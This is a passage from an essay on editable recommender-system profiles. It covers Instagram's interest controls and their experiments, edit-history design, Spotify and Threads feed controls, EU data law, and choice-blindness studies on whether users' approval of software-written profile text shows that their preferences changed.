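| User watches more of it | Interested | Removed | Removed |
| User stops for several months | Expired | Removed | Removed |
| User cancels the removal | None | None | Nothing, until new evidence appears |

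The inferred profile keeps changing as new activity adds interests and old ones expire as their evidence ages. Neither process changes the column of edits, so updates can't restore a deleted entry, unlike in the MovieLens trial.

A program using Kay's software could apply a similar rule, ranking statements above observations, or a different one. Instagram's users can change their edits but not the rule. Guo and colleagues describe the displayed list as a set of labels and don't mention showing users the videos behind each label, although the system has already found those videos.

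An interest that the user adds, such as "painting", goes through a different process. It is a request, so it doesn't need evidence of past behaviour, and the user may never have watched a painting video. The system converts the user's words to a standard form, checks them against Meta's policies and either accepts the interest at once or displays an error.

Users can also promote an interest that the software inferred, which moves it to the part of the record that doesn't expire. A single tap can therefore make a passing interest permanent. The student could do this during two weeks of enthusiasm for war films and find the entry still there a year later.

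### From "Painting" to a painting video

A new entry is useless if the recommender has no painting videos to choose from. Guo and colleagues therefore use each interest to find candidates in four ways:

- They search for the words in the label, along with variations that depend on the user's profile.
- They look for videos near the label in an embedding space.
- They start from videos in the user's history that support the interest, and look for others that the same people engaged with.
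- A generative model proposes videos for that user and interest.

The third method needs a history, so a request for something entirely new depends at first on the other methods, mainly the first two. A separate model then removes off-topic candidates, and the rest join the ordinary pool.

The painting videos would probably rank low at this stage, because the ranker has no record of this user responding to one, so CLEAR temporarily raises their scores. It can also reserve a few places near the top of the feed for a recent request, which guarantees that the user sees some matching videos, however low the ranker scores them.

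The opposite danger is a feed with nothing but paintings. A part of the system called Fireball counts how many videos on each interest the user has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender chose by itself. The count falls with time. Guo and colleagues don't publish the rate, but suppose it halves every day. A user who sees eight painting videos on Monday and none afterwards has a count of

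8 × (1/2)³ = 1

on Thursday. If the system fetches more when the count drops below 2, the supply resumes that day. In a six-day experiment with randomly assigned users, counting in real time and adjusting the limits reduced the number of "flooding days" by 15.4 per cent compared with counting once a day. Guo and colleagues don't define a flooding day, though it is presumably one on which a single topic took over the feed.

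The system reserves places in this supply for recent requests, but it prepares more videos in advance for an older request only if that request passes a threshold of recent views. If the threshold counts views of videos on that topic, someone who asks for painting and never watches it will keep the entry on the list, but the entry will gradually lose much of its effect. In that case, the rule that edits override inferences would determine what the profile contains, but behaviour would still influence how much each entry matters.

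Whatever the user watches or likes among these videos also enters their history, which the ordinary recommender later uses to find painting videos on its own. Guo and colleagues intend this, and it is a sensible way to introduce a new interest to a recommender. But the history then shows an interest in painting partly because the app supplied painting videos, much as a MovieLens summary might influence the ratings that later support it.

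### How often the app met a request

On average, users received at least one matching video later the same day for 79.6 per cent of the interests they had just added. The figure covers one week on Instagram and includes only users who watched more than ten videos after the edit.

Some of these videos would have appeared without the edit. To measure its effect, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to the full system or to one of four versions with progressively more parts switched off. The table shows how much each step reduced same-day delivery.

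| Part switched off, in order | Further loss, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for added interests | 8.7 |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Special searches for matching videos | 13.7 |
| Everything | 33.5 |

If the full system met about 80 per cent of requests in this experiment, as it did in the weekly figures, then roughly 46 per cent would have received a matching video with all these parts turned off. The real figure may differ somewhat because the experiment used a narrower definition of success. Even so, about a third of the interests people added got a video that day because of the special treatment. This is the only experiment described so far that used random assignment to measure how real users' edits affected a live feed.

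The individual figures depend on the order in which the parts were removed. When the researchers switched off the higher scores, the reserved places could still deliver a painting video, which probably made the loss smaller. On a stricter measure, whether a match appeared among the first 16 videos, the three parts contributed about equally, at 12 to 13 points each.

Meta's software decides whether a video counts as a match, so Guo and colleagues had a different model analyse a sample independently. It rated 87.2 per cent of the views as on topic. Versions of this check agreed with human judgments on 93 to 98 per cent of 137 test cases. One of the off-topic views may have resembled a case in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, in which the reporter added "snowboarding" and soon saw a clip with that label that showed freestyle skiing.

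Among eligible users who had added at least one interest, 82.6 per cent had matching videos in at least 5 per cent of their recommendations. This is weaker evidence that edits work, because a football fan who adds "football" would probably have reached 5 per cent without adding it.

### When the user asks for less

The basic filter for a suppressed interest removes candidates from the same cluster of similar content. If the interest is reality TV, the filter could miss a reality TV clip that the software has put in another cluster, such as celebrity news. Guo and colleagues tested adding a step that moves down ordinary recommendations resembling the suppressed interest.

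They randomly assigned users to the filter alone or with this addition, and measured the share of suppressed interests that still appeared in recommended videos. With the addition, the share was lower by 11.8 per cent on the same day, 21.8 per cent after 7 days, 15.3 per cent after 14 days and 24.0 per cent after 28 days.

These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the shares themselves. If half of all suppressed interests reappeared the same day with the filter alone, the addition would have reduced this to 44 per cent, which would be a poor result for someone trying to avoid a topic. If one in 20 reappeared, it would have reduced this to 4.4 per cent, which would be quite good.

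The experiment also compares two ways of suppressing an interest, so it can't measure the effect of suppression compared with doing nothing. The earlier experiment included versions with the negative filters off, but Guo and colleagues report only how those versions handled additions. A user who removes "Reality TV" will probably see less of it, but how much less is unknown.

### More likes, less viewing

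People with added interests responded to matching videos in a rather mixed way:

| Measure | Videos matching an added interest | Their other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative tap | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Share skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | |

People liked the requested videos more often but watched them for less time. They may have been asking for things they approve of more than they watch, like the young adults who wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. The requested videos could also have been shorter, or less well chosen, since the app knows little about a new interest and about one in eight of the videos was off topic. Guo and colleagues did not assign the two sets of videos they compared at random, so any of these explanations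 is possible.

They also compared the requested videos with those people watched through Instagram's search, where users also state what they want. The requested videos got 1.9 times as many likes per view and held people's attention 26 per cent longer. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because someone looking through search results for one particular video will skip most of them.

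A better test would compare overall viewing between people whose requests took effect and people whose requests didn't. The experiment that switched off parts of CLEAR had suitable groups, but the published results cover only whether users received matching videos, so they can't show whether users were happier or spent less time in the app.

A related Meta system provides some evidence on satisfaction. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe software that keeps a written profile of a person's likes and dislikes and uses it to rearrange the feed. A language model scores how well each post matches the profile, and the system removes posts with very low scores. It ranks the others by

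final score = α × match with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

where α works like the weight on the text in TEARS. Meta's ordinary predictions were poor at recognising what people had asked for. The top tenth of posts that fitted a user's stated wishes had a predicted chance of at least 20.8 per cent of getting a "Show Less" click, and for posts that conflicted with those wishes the figure was 19.9 per cent.

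In an experiment lasting several months, some adults in the US and Canada could say why they disliked a post by tapping reasons that a language model had written for it. One version used their answers to change the feed, and another only offered the new buttons. The table shows how each version differed from the ordinary feed.

| | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
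| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The new buttons attracted more clicks, but feedback improved the feed only when the ranking responded to it. The gains were small, which isn't surprising because the figures include people who never used the buttons. The experiment doesn't show how writing requests or editing a list of interests would affect satisfaction, because users could do neither.

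### What the list doesn't cover

The Your Algorithm page shows the top entries from a larger set of interests, and that set is only one of the recommender's inputs. This differs greatly from the proposal to recommend from text alone. Meta says Facebook's version combines people's written requests with "everything we already understand" about what they enjoy.

Meta has published some of the other information that Instagram uses to recommend posts. *Instagram Explore AI system* describes how Explore gathers up to 1,500 posts, narrows them to 100 and ranks these by how likely the user is to do things such as like a post or watch more than 95 per cent of a video. For the main feed, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists inputs such as the user's type of phone, how often they opened the app in the past week and how long they spent on an author's posts over 84 days. None of this is on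 the list of interests that users can edit. A user who has suppressed reality TV could still see a reality star's holiday videos because of the time they spent on that star's earlier posts.

The list also accepts only certain kinds of request. Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* reports that topics such as "rescue dogs" and "parenting humor" worked, but a request for "posts from people I follow" returned "no results found". An earlier attempt to see fewer "ads" also failed. The app did accept "sponsored content" and "AI" as things to see less of, but the reporter suspected that choosing "AI" would remove videos about AI and leave those made with it.

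Facebook's page has a list of interests, a "not interested in" list and a box for requests in the user's own words, according to Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?*. The reporter did not yet have the feature and wondered whether it would work for a request for less AI-generated content. Such a request is about how a video was made, so a system that matches topics may be unable to act on it.

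### Agency, or the appearance of it

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained the purpose of the page in a June 2026 post on Threads, which has its own version of these controls. In the post, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, he argues that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that following "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. The software kept learning from what people did, but they had no good way to tell it what they wanted. Language models can now describe clusters of content in ordinary words, so an app can show people the interests it has inferred and let them respond. Mosseri calls topics only a start and says Instagram is working on letting users ask for people, moods and types of content.

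Social Media Today is more sceptical and describes the page as closer to "the illusion of control". It argues that most people won't use it, that its main value to Meta is good publicity, and that Meta is unlikely to give users much control if editing reduces the time they spend in the app. Its complaint that Instagram still has no feed limited to accounts people follow isn't quite right, because Instagram has a separate Following feed, although users have to select it.

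"Illusion" is too strong a word for additions, since switching off the software behind them clearly reduced how many requests the app met. The claim that few people edit is harder to judge. Guo and colleagues don't report what share of users change their lists, how many changes they make or how often they reverse them. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that early results showed "over 80% retention among users who engage with it", but that figure doesn't show how many users engage with the feature in the first place.

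Meta's researchers expect few people to edit their interests. Xu and colleagues call the share of people who volunteer feedback "naturally limited" and note that everyone else mostly gets the ordinary ranking. Even among MovieLens enthusiasts, only about 12 per cent edited their summaries. Instagram is considering ways to make its page easier to notice, including letting people open it by pulling down the home screen and putting topic controls between Reels. These changes would probably lead more people to edit, but people who open an app to be entertained may still prefer not to manage a list.

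Mosseri believes that giving people more control is in Meta's business interest. It may be, if people who can correct their feeds are less likely to leave. But Li told investors that revenue depends on engagement, and reported large increases in viewing time. People watched the videos they requested for 10 per cent less time than their other recommendations. If editing also reduces total viewing, Meta will have a reason to limit how much the list can do. Meta could test whether it does by giving the page to randomly chosen users and comparing their viewing and satisfaction with everyone else's a few months later.

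## What a profile's edit history has to contain

Users of the news app that Park audited in October 2026 could revise their stated preferences, but the app's database kept only the current version, with no record of when a user had last changed it or whether they ever had. The rest of the activity had dates, including 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks between January and June 2026.

The database held 1,583 profiles, each listing the news categories and publishers a user had selected. Among the 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, 77 per cent had selected the category they clicked on most. That is only 15 percentage points more than the 62 per cent who would have matched if the selections had been shuffled at random among users. One category attracted 69 per cent of all clicks, so many users probably clicked most on the same category.

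Park also compared each user's selections with the three categories they clicked on most:

overlap = categories on both lists / categories on either list

If someone selected politics, sport and technology but mostly read politics, business and crime, the overlap would be 1/5, or 0.2. The actual average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when selections were randomly exchanged.

The app's recommendations also matched users' clicks only slightly better than chance. On days when the app logged a list of recommendations for a user, 11.3 per cent of that user's clicks were on listed articles. Lists of the same length, drawn at random from everything the app recommended that day, would have contained 9.1 per cent of the clicks. Nearly two-thirds of all clicks came through the app's headline sections. Park did not directly compare stated preferences with recommendations.

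### What the missing dates ruled out

Suppose two users have both selected business news and read a lot of it. One selected it in January and then began reading. The other read it for five months and updated her profile in June to match. The first profile predicted its owner's reading and the second described it afterward, but the database looks the same for both.

Park therefore couldn't say whether stated preferences predict reading. A mismatch between the two was also hard to interpret, because the profile might be out of date or the user might still want the selected topics but click on other things. Park also couldn't check whether revising a profile had changed anyone's recommendations.

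The gap also limited Park's attempt at forecasting. Park used a model to predict, from behaviour between January and March, which users' clicks from April to June would differ most from their profiles. Given one user with a large mismatch and one with a small mismatch, the model ranked them correctly 73 per cent of the time. But Park had to leave the weights in each profile out of the model, because a user might have set them after March, and had to calculate the mismatch from the same undated profiles.

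Park recommends that apps log every edit and keep dated copies of profiles. In this app, users revised the profiles themselves after sign-up, so dates would have been enough to answer most of these questions. Dates are less informative when software makes most of the changes.

### Profiles that software keeps rewriting

*RECAP* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Each profile has at most eight entries, each with a topic and a short description. The software takes up to 500 videos that a person has watched for at least seven seconds and processes them in batches of 50, so a full history updates the profile ten times.

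For each batch of new videos, a language model reads the profile's current entries and the videos' captions. It lists the entries that the batch supports, rewords some of them and proposes new ones, citing the videos behind each. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules. It adds a new entry only if at least two videos support it, and it removes weak, stale entries when the profile is full.

Like the model that writes LangPTune's profiles, the language model learned from feedback on the profiles it wrote. The feedback measured how well they matched what people watched and skipped. In a seven-day trial, using the profiles as an extra input raised the average time people spent in the app by 0.139 per cent. The paper describes no screen where users can read or edit their profiles.

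Before training, another language model discarded watches and skips that didn't fit the user's recent interests, about a third of the feedback. Most of these were probably noise, such as videos that played while someone was distracted. But the first few videos of a new interest wouldn't fit the old ones either, so the filter may also have removed early signs of changing tastes.

Other systems remove signs of change from the text itself. *KVUse* (2026) instructs its language model to combine the old profile and new activity into a single paragraph without mentioning "the update, the previous profile, or the passage of time". This is sensible for a ranker, which needs a person's current preferences. But readers can't tell from the paragraph that anything has changed, so the history has to be stored separately.

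An ordinary program is probably a better tool than the language model for keeping a profile's edit history. When Zhao and colleagues had the model track how long each interest had lasted and when it last appeared, it made frequent mistakes that made profiles hard to trace over time, so they gave the job to an ordinary program.

### What each entry should record

Every entry in an edit history needs the time of the change and the full text before and after it. Recording only the changed words is not enough, because a ranker reads the whole profile and an automatic rewrite can drop something nobody meant to delete, such as the MovieLens user's note about a girlfriend. A 300-word profile takes up about two kilobytes, so a year of weekly copies would take less storage than most photographs.

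Keeping both texts also allows a simple check for missing entries. The text before each change should be identical to the text after the previous one:

text before change n = text after change n − 1

If they differ, something altered the profile without leaving a record.

The history should also record who or what drafted each change, separately from who approved it. This distinguishes a user who typed "no war films" from one who only tapped "Accept" under a sentence written by software.

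For the same reason, the record should include the question the user was asked, the available answers and the part of the profile on the screen. If an app displays five of a person's 30 interests and the person leaves them unchanged, we learn nothing about the other 25. The record should also include the recommendations the person had recently seen, since people can't choose films they were never shown.

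RECAP's language model cites videos as evidence for each profile entry, but the program uses these citations only to apply its rules and leaves them out of the profile text. If the system kept the citations with each change, much as Kay's accretion method keeps evidence, an auditor could check whether a rewrite was based on new viewing. Users could also add evidence, such as a note that they watched four films for school.

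The edit history has to record the system's version because different versions can describe the same behaviour differently. Zhao and colleagues compared how three versions described the relationship videos one person watched. The first called the interest "Relationship Tarot Readings", the next "Romantic Relationship Predictions" and the final one "Relationship Conflict Resolution Stories". If Kuaishou had replaced the first version with the final one, this person would seem to have lost interest in tarot and taken up conflict resolution without watching anything new.

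Finally, the history should say what the change did to the recommendations. Comparing Monday's list with Tuesday's would confuse the effect of an edit with that of new releases and new viewing. A better method is to rank the same films twice at the same moment, once with the old text and once with the new, and leave every other input unchanged:

effect = war films in the top 20 with the new text − war films in the top 20 with the old text

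With UPR, such a measure would have warned users who replaced romance with crime that their edit had hardly changed the list.

### Ten weeks of one profile

The student's case shows how much these fields can change an auditor's conclusions. Suppose her film site updates her profile automatically and she can edit it at any time. Over ten weeks, the text changes like this:

| Week | Profile text |
|---|---|
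| 1 | Enjoys light comedies. |
| 3 | Enjoys light comedies. Strong interest in films about the Second World War. |
| 4 | Enjoys light comedies. |
| 7 | Enjoys light comedies and stirring stories from the past. |
| 9 | Enjoys light comedies and costume dramas. |

An auditor who has only the final text in week 10 learns that the profile describes the student as liking light comedies and costume dramas. Nothing in the text suggests that it was ever different.

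With the dated texts, the auditor can count four changes and will probably see a believable account of a student exploring a new subject. In this account, she took up war films and dropped them within a week. Three weeks later she became interested in the past again, this time more broadly, and then narrowed that interest to costume dramas.

The remaining fields tell a different story:

| Week | Drafted by | Evidence | What she saw | System version | Films in top 20, old text → new text |
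|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Software | Four war films | Nothing | A | War films: 1 → 6 |
| 4 | Student | Her note that the films were for school | Her profile and the four films | A | War films: 6 → 1 |
| 7 | Software | The same four war films | Nothing | B | Costume dramas: 1 → 6 |
| 9 | Software; she accepted | Three costume dramas watched since week 7 | The new sentence and an "Accept" button | B | Costume dramas: 6 → 7 |

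A user watched four war films for school, and in week 3 the software mistook them for a personal interest. She corrected her profile in week 4 and had watched no more war films by week 7, when the site installed a new version of the software. The new version rewrote her profile from the same four films, describing their appeal rather than their subject, and nobody told her about the change.

Only the change in week 9 could reflect a change in what she wants, and even that is doubtful. The rewrite in week 7 had filled her recommendations with costume dramas, so she had many more chances to watch one. Suppose the site showed her 4 costume dramas in the first six weeks and she watched 1, then showed her 12 over the next two weeks and she watched 3. Her viewing tripled, but in both periods she watched a quarter of the costume dramas she was shown. These numbers are too small to prove that her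 taste stayed the same, but they are not evidence that it changed.

Her acceptance is better evidence that she likes costume dramas than that she has started to like them. It also had little effect, because the site was already recommending them. No field in the table records whether she considered the sentence carefully before tapping "Accept."

Leaving out some of the fields would bring back part of the false story. If the table listed the author of each change but not the evidence or the version, the rewrite in week 7 would look like a response to something she had recently watched. If it left out the effect on recommendations, she would seem to have found the three costume dramas on her own.

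A site that logged only the edits she made or accepted would do even worse, because the history would skip from week 4 to week 9. The check on consecutive texts would at least reveal the gap, because her profile was "Enjoys light comedies" after the week 4 edit but already mentioned stirring stories from the past before the week 9 edit.

### What Spotify and Threads keep

Spotify and Threads accept requests in ordinary words, but they treat old requests differently. Spotify's Taste Profile shows people a short description of their taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks, and lets them write notes asking for more or less of something. It reached the US on 23 September 2026 as a test version for adults with paid accounts, according to TechRadar's *Spotify is bringing its algorithm-amending Taste Profile tool to listeners*.

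Digital Trends reports that Spotify users can edit or delete their notes and see a note's effect within a few hours. According to Spotify's help page *Taste Profile*, the delay is a few minutes, and the feature can't apply rules such as "never show". The page doesn't describe a way to see earlier descriptions or deleted notes. Without one, a listener who notices that the description has changed would have to remember what it used to say.

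Deleting a note may not remove its influence. Android Authority's *Spotify might finally let you tell it what you actually like* (2026) examined code from an app version released before the feature was available. A message in the code warned users that a deleted note would have "less impact" on their profile. The code also limited the number of notes, so someone at the limit would have to delete an old note to write a new one. Spotify may have changed both before the launch. If it kept the limit, users would delete some notes only to make room, and a dated list of changes would make those deletions look like changes of taste.

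An older Spotify control is closer to what the student needs. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that people play music to fall asleep, play it for their children or share an account, and don't want this listening to affect their recommendations. Users have been able to exclude playlists since February 2023, and can now also exclude single tracks. By excluding music, they dispute the evidence behind the profile rather than its description, and they can reverse the exclusion later. Android Authority reports that an exclusion reduces the influence of those plays, and that the change can take up to 48 hours.

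On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users' requests to change their feeds are temporary. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of a topic. The request changes the user's feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). In June 2026 Meta added Your Algo, a private version that lets users choose how long a request lasts (Meta, *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, 2026).

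| | How long a request lasts | What users can remove | Access to old requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste Profile | No stated limit | Any note | None described |
| Dear Algo | Three days | Active requests | Users can view expired ones |
| Your Algo | One, three or seven days | Requests, through a page shared with Dear Algo | Not stated |

Creative Collaboration's *‘Dear Algo,’ Threads made it easy for me to control my feed’s* (2026) mentions a list of expired requests, which is the closest either company comes to an edit history. Letting requests expire also suits temporary wishes, such as the student's for the weekend with her little brother.

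Threads also provides some of the information an auditor would want about the effects of requests. Threads labels posts that appear because of a request, its head, Connor Hayes, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. But he adds that if people engage with many of those posts, the main recommender should learn to keep showing similar ones. A three-day request for basketball could therefore still affect someone's feed a month later, even though the list of requests shows it as expired.

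Hayes also says that Threads rejects some requests, mainly for content it doesn't allow or recommend and for topics with too few posts. A useful history would record these rejections. Otherwise an auditor might see that someone asked for more posts about a rare hobby but never engaged with any, and conclude that the request was insincere.

Users can also adopt another person's request by reposting it, and some may do so because it is funny. The request then controls their feed even though they didn't write it. If the edit history recorded only the text and the date, it would attribute the words to the wrong person.

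### Who could inspect the history

The student has the clearest claim to see her own history. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. The company must also tell them how long it expects to keep the data and, if it got the data from somewhere else, what it knows about the source. The right to a copy would normally cover an existing edit history, but Article 15 doesn't require a company to create one. If Park's news app were subject to the GDPR, a user who asked for old preferences would receive only the current ones.

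Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete data that is incomplete, if necessary by adding a statement. The sentence about the student's strong interest in war films was false, but the history accurately records that software wrote it in week 3. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because the purpose of the script is to show what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, the site should probably correct the student's current profile, leave the old entry in the history and attach her explanation to it.

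Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent that the company relied on. There are exceptions, including for data needed for a legal claim. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires, which counts against a permanent edit history. But companies must also be able to show that they comply, and a dated record of corrections would help them do so.

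The EU's Digital Services Act covers how recommenders work rather than what they have recorded about one person. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can change them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a recommendation option that isn't based on profiling. A company could comply with both articles and still overwrite every profile each night without keeping earlier versions.

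The option without profiling could still be useful to an auditor. If the student had switched to it in weeks 7 and 8, the rewritten profile couldn't have filled her recommendations with costume dramas, and any she watched would be better evidence of her own taste. The history should therefore record when the recommender was using her profile.

Outsiders have less access. In Park's audit, only authorised staff could use the raw logs, and the company did not ask users for separate consent to the research. Park published totals but not the logs, because dated records of what someone read can identify that person even without a name. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks to society as a whole, so a dispute about one student's film profile would not qualify.

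A complete history conflicts with privacy because the entries that matter most in a dispute may be the ones the user most wants to erase. Suppose software infers from a few videos that someone is interested in coping with depression. The user deletes the entry, and an update restores it. To prove this, the user needs a record of the entry, the deletion and the restoration. But that record also preserves the entry for anyone who later gets access, such as a partner who picks up the phone or an employee of the company. Histories can also contain information about other people, like the MovieLens user's girlfriend, who may never have agreed to be included.

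One compromise is to delete the texts and the evidence after a few months but keep the date, author and system version of each change. An auditor could still see that software had rewritten the student's profile twice without telling her, and that the rewrite in week 7 came with a new system version. The auditor could no longer tell that the changes concerned war films, or that the software had reused evidence she had disputed.

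Another option is to store the history on the user's own device. Spotify does this with the memory of its experimental AI agent, Studio. Users can inspect or delete that memory, although Studio always has access to their Spotify account information. If only the student had the full history, the film site's staff couldn't browse it, but she could alter it before showing it to an auditor.

The site could guard against this by keeping a fingerprint of each entry, a number that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a single letter. Each fingerprint would also depend on the one before:

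fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An auditor could recalculate the fingerprints from the student's copy and compare them with the site's, which would expose any altered or missing entry. Since someone could guess a short entry by trying likely sentences, each one should also include a secret random number, stored only on her device.

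Fingerprints would let the student erase the texts and leave the site with numbers that nobody can read. But if she erased her only copy, she could no longer prove that the software had used the four war films again after she told it they were for school. Fingerprints also can't guarantee that the site recorded the right evidence.

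## Whether approving an edit shows that a preference changed

Suppose the film site keeps a complete edit history and nobody has tampered with it. According to the history, the student tapped "Accept" in week 9 under a sentence that software had drafted, "Enjoys light comedies and costume dramas". Her approval shows that her preferences changed only if four things are true:

1. She read the new text.
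2. She understood it.
3. She judged it by her own wishes.
4. Those wishes had changed since the previous text.

There is a reasonable case for all four. The text is one short sentence in ordinary words. She can tell what she enjoys better than the site can, and she had a reason to reject a false sentence because it would lead to worse film recommendations. Anyone who doubts her approval seems to be claiming to know her mind better than she does.

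How much an approval proves depends on how often she would also have approved a wrong edit:

odds that the edit is right, after approval = odds before × (approval rate for right edits / approval rate for wrong edits)

If a user accepts every correct edit and a tenth of the incorrect ones, her approval multiplies the odds that an edit is correct by ten. If she accepts every edit, correct or not, her approval doesn't change those odds.

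### Accepting text that software wrote

The profile studies described so far did not measure both of these rates, but an experiment on students' writing measured something similar. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course each wrote a short proposal, and a language model suggested eight revisions to it. The researchers made four of these deliberately bad. For example, one cited invented references and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

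| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 81% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 2.1 |

Half the suggestions were sound. Of those approved without a reason, only about 55 per cent were sound, compared with 68 per cent of those approved with a reason.

People presumably know more about their taste in films than these students knew about data analysis, so their approval of a profile should be better evidence. But people are also quick to approve drafts about their own opinions. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. A language model then drafted a version from a writer's numerical rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer had to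 edit the draft until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23 per cent of the drafts, mostly in small ways. They preferred the draft to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. The drafts made the writers seem more confident and more extreme, and most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. Warning the writers that AI tends to have this effect did not reliably change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

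The writers evidently read and understood the drafts, but many did not realise, or did not mind, how the words would come across. Similarly, the student may see little difference between "enjoys costume dramas" and "has a passion for costume dramas" in a profile, but the ranker could produce quite different lists from the two phrases.

People are also more likely to accept text that is well written. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an AI assistant readily accepted suggestions they only tangentially agreed with, partly because they admired the wording and partly because accepting took little effort. Vague text is also easy to accept because people tend to see general descriptions of personality as uniquely true of themselves, which *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) discusses as the Barnum effect. "Stirring stories from the past", the phrase in the student's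 week 7 profile, would suit almost anyone who watches films.

### Explaining choices they never made

The third premise is that people compare the text with their own wishes. Experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness cast doubt on this. In the first, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

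Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including those they reported noticing only afterwards. They explained the false choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Others described the face they had chosen while looking at the wrong one, so their first preference had left some trace.

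*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people picked the better of two AI-written answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labelled it as their choice. They noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

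Personal relevance made little difference to the adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, who noticed 11.1 per cent of swaps involving self-relevant items and 9.5 per cent of the others. Political opinions are a stronger test of whether such results extend to the student's profile, which she cares about more than people care about photographs of strangers or other people's questions. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a survey during an election campaign in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did the same on a tablet in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, and Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political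 decisions*. The table also includes a Singaporean repeat of the face experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), and a recent German challenge to the whole idea, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025).

| Study | What people had chosen | Alterations noticed or corrected at the time |
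|---|---|---|
| Wu | The better of two AI-written answers | 9% |
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | The more attractive of two faces | 13% |
| Taya and colleagues | The more attractive of two faces | 17% |
| Hall and colleagues | Political opinions, Sweden | At most 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political opinions, Argentina | 45% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | Political opinions, Sweden | 48% |
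| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | The more beautiful of two photographs | 56% |

The rates vary too much for any one of them to apply to profiles. The tablet survey is the closest comparison because participants reviewed a record of their own views and could correct it with a "change" button. They still left about half of the false answers uncorrected.

Grassi and colleagues argue that many people notice a swap without mentioning it. Their 41 participants looked at each photograph on a screen for five seconds. When the researchers later explained the swaps and showed them a sheet of all the pairs, participants identified 84 per cent of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked few others. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped photographs than at others, even when they did not report the swap. Ten people had reported nothing, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were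 part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

This is good evidence that the earlier experiments exaggerated how little people know about their own choices, although participants who look longer and see eight swaps have a better chance of noticing. It gives less reason to trust the approvals in an edit history. Wu points out that in AI training data, a person who notices a swap but keeps quiet leaves the same record as one who never noticed. The student might likewise see that a sentence was wrong, assume the site had a reason for it, and tap "Accept". Whether people notice errors still matters for design, since an easier way to object would help only those who do.

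### When a false record changes the person

A false entry that someone approves can also become true. Strandberg and colleagues used a tablet to ask 140 people for their views on 12 political statements, then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants answered the same questions again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many of the new answers were on the opposite side from the original.

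| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| False answer accepted | 73% | 41% |
| False answer corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Answer not altered | 11% | 12% |

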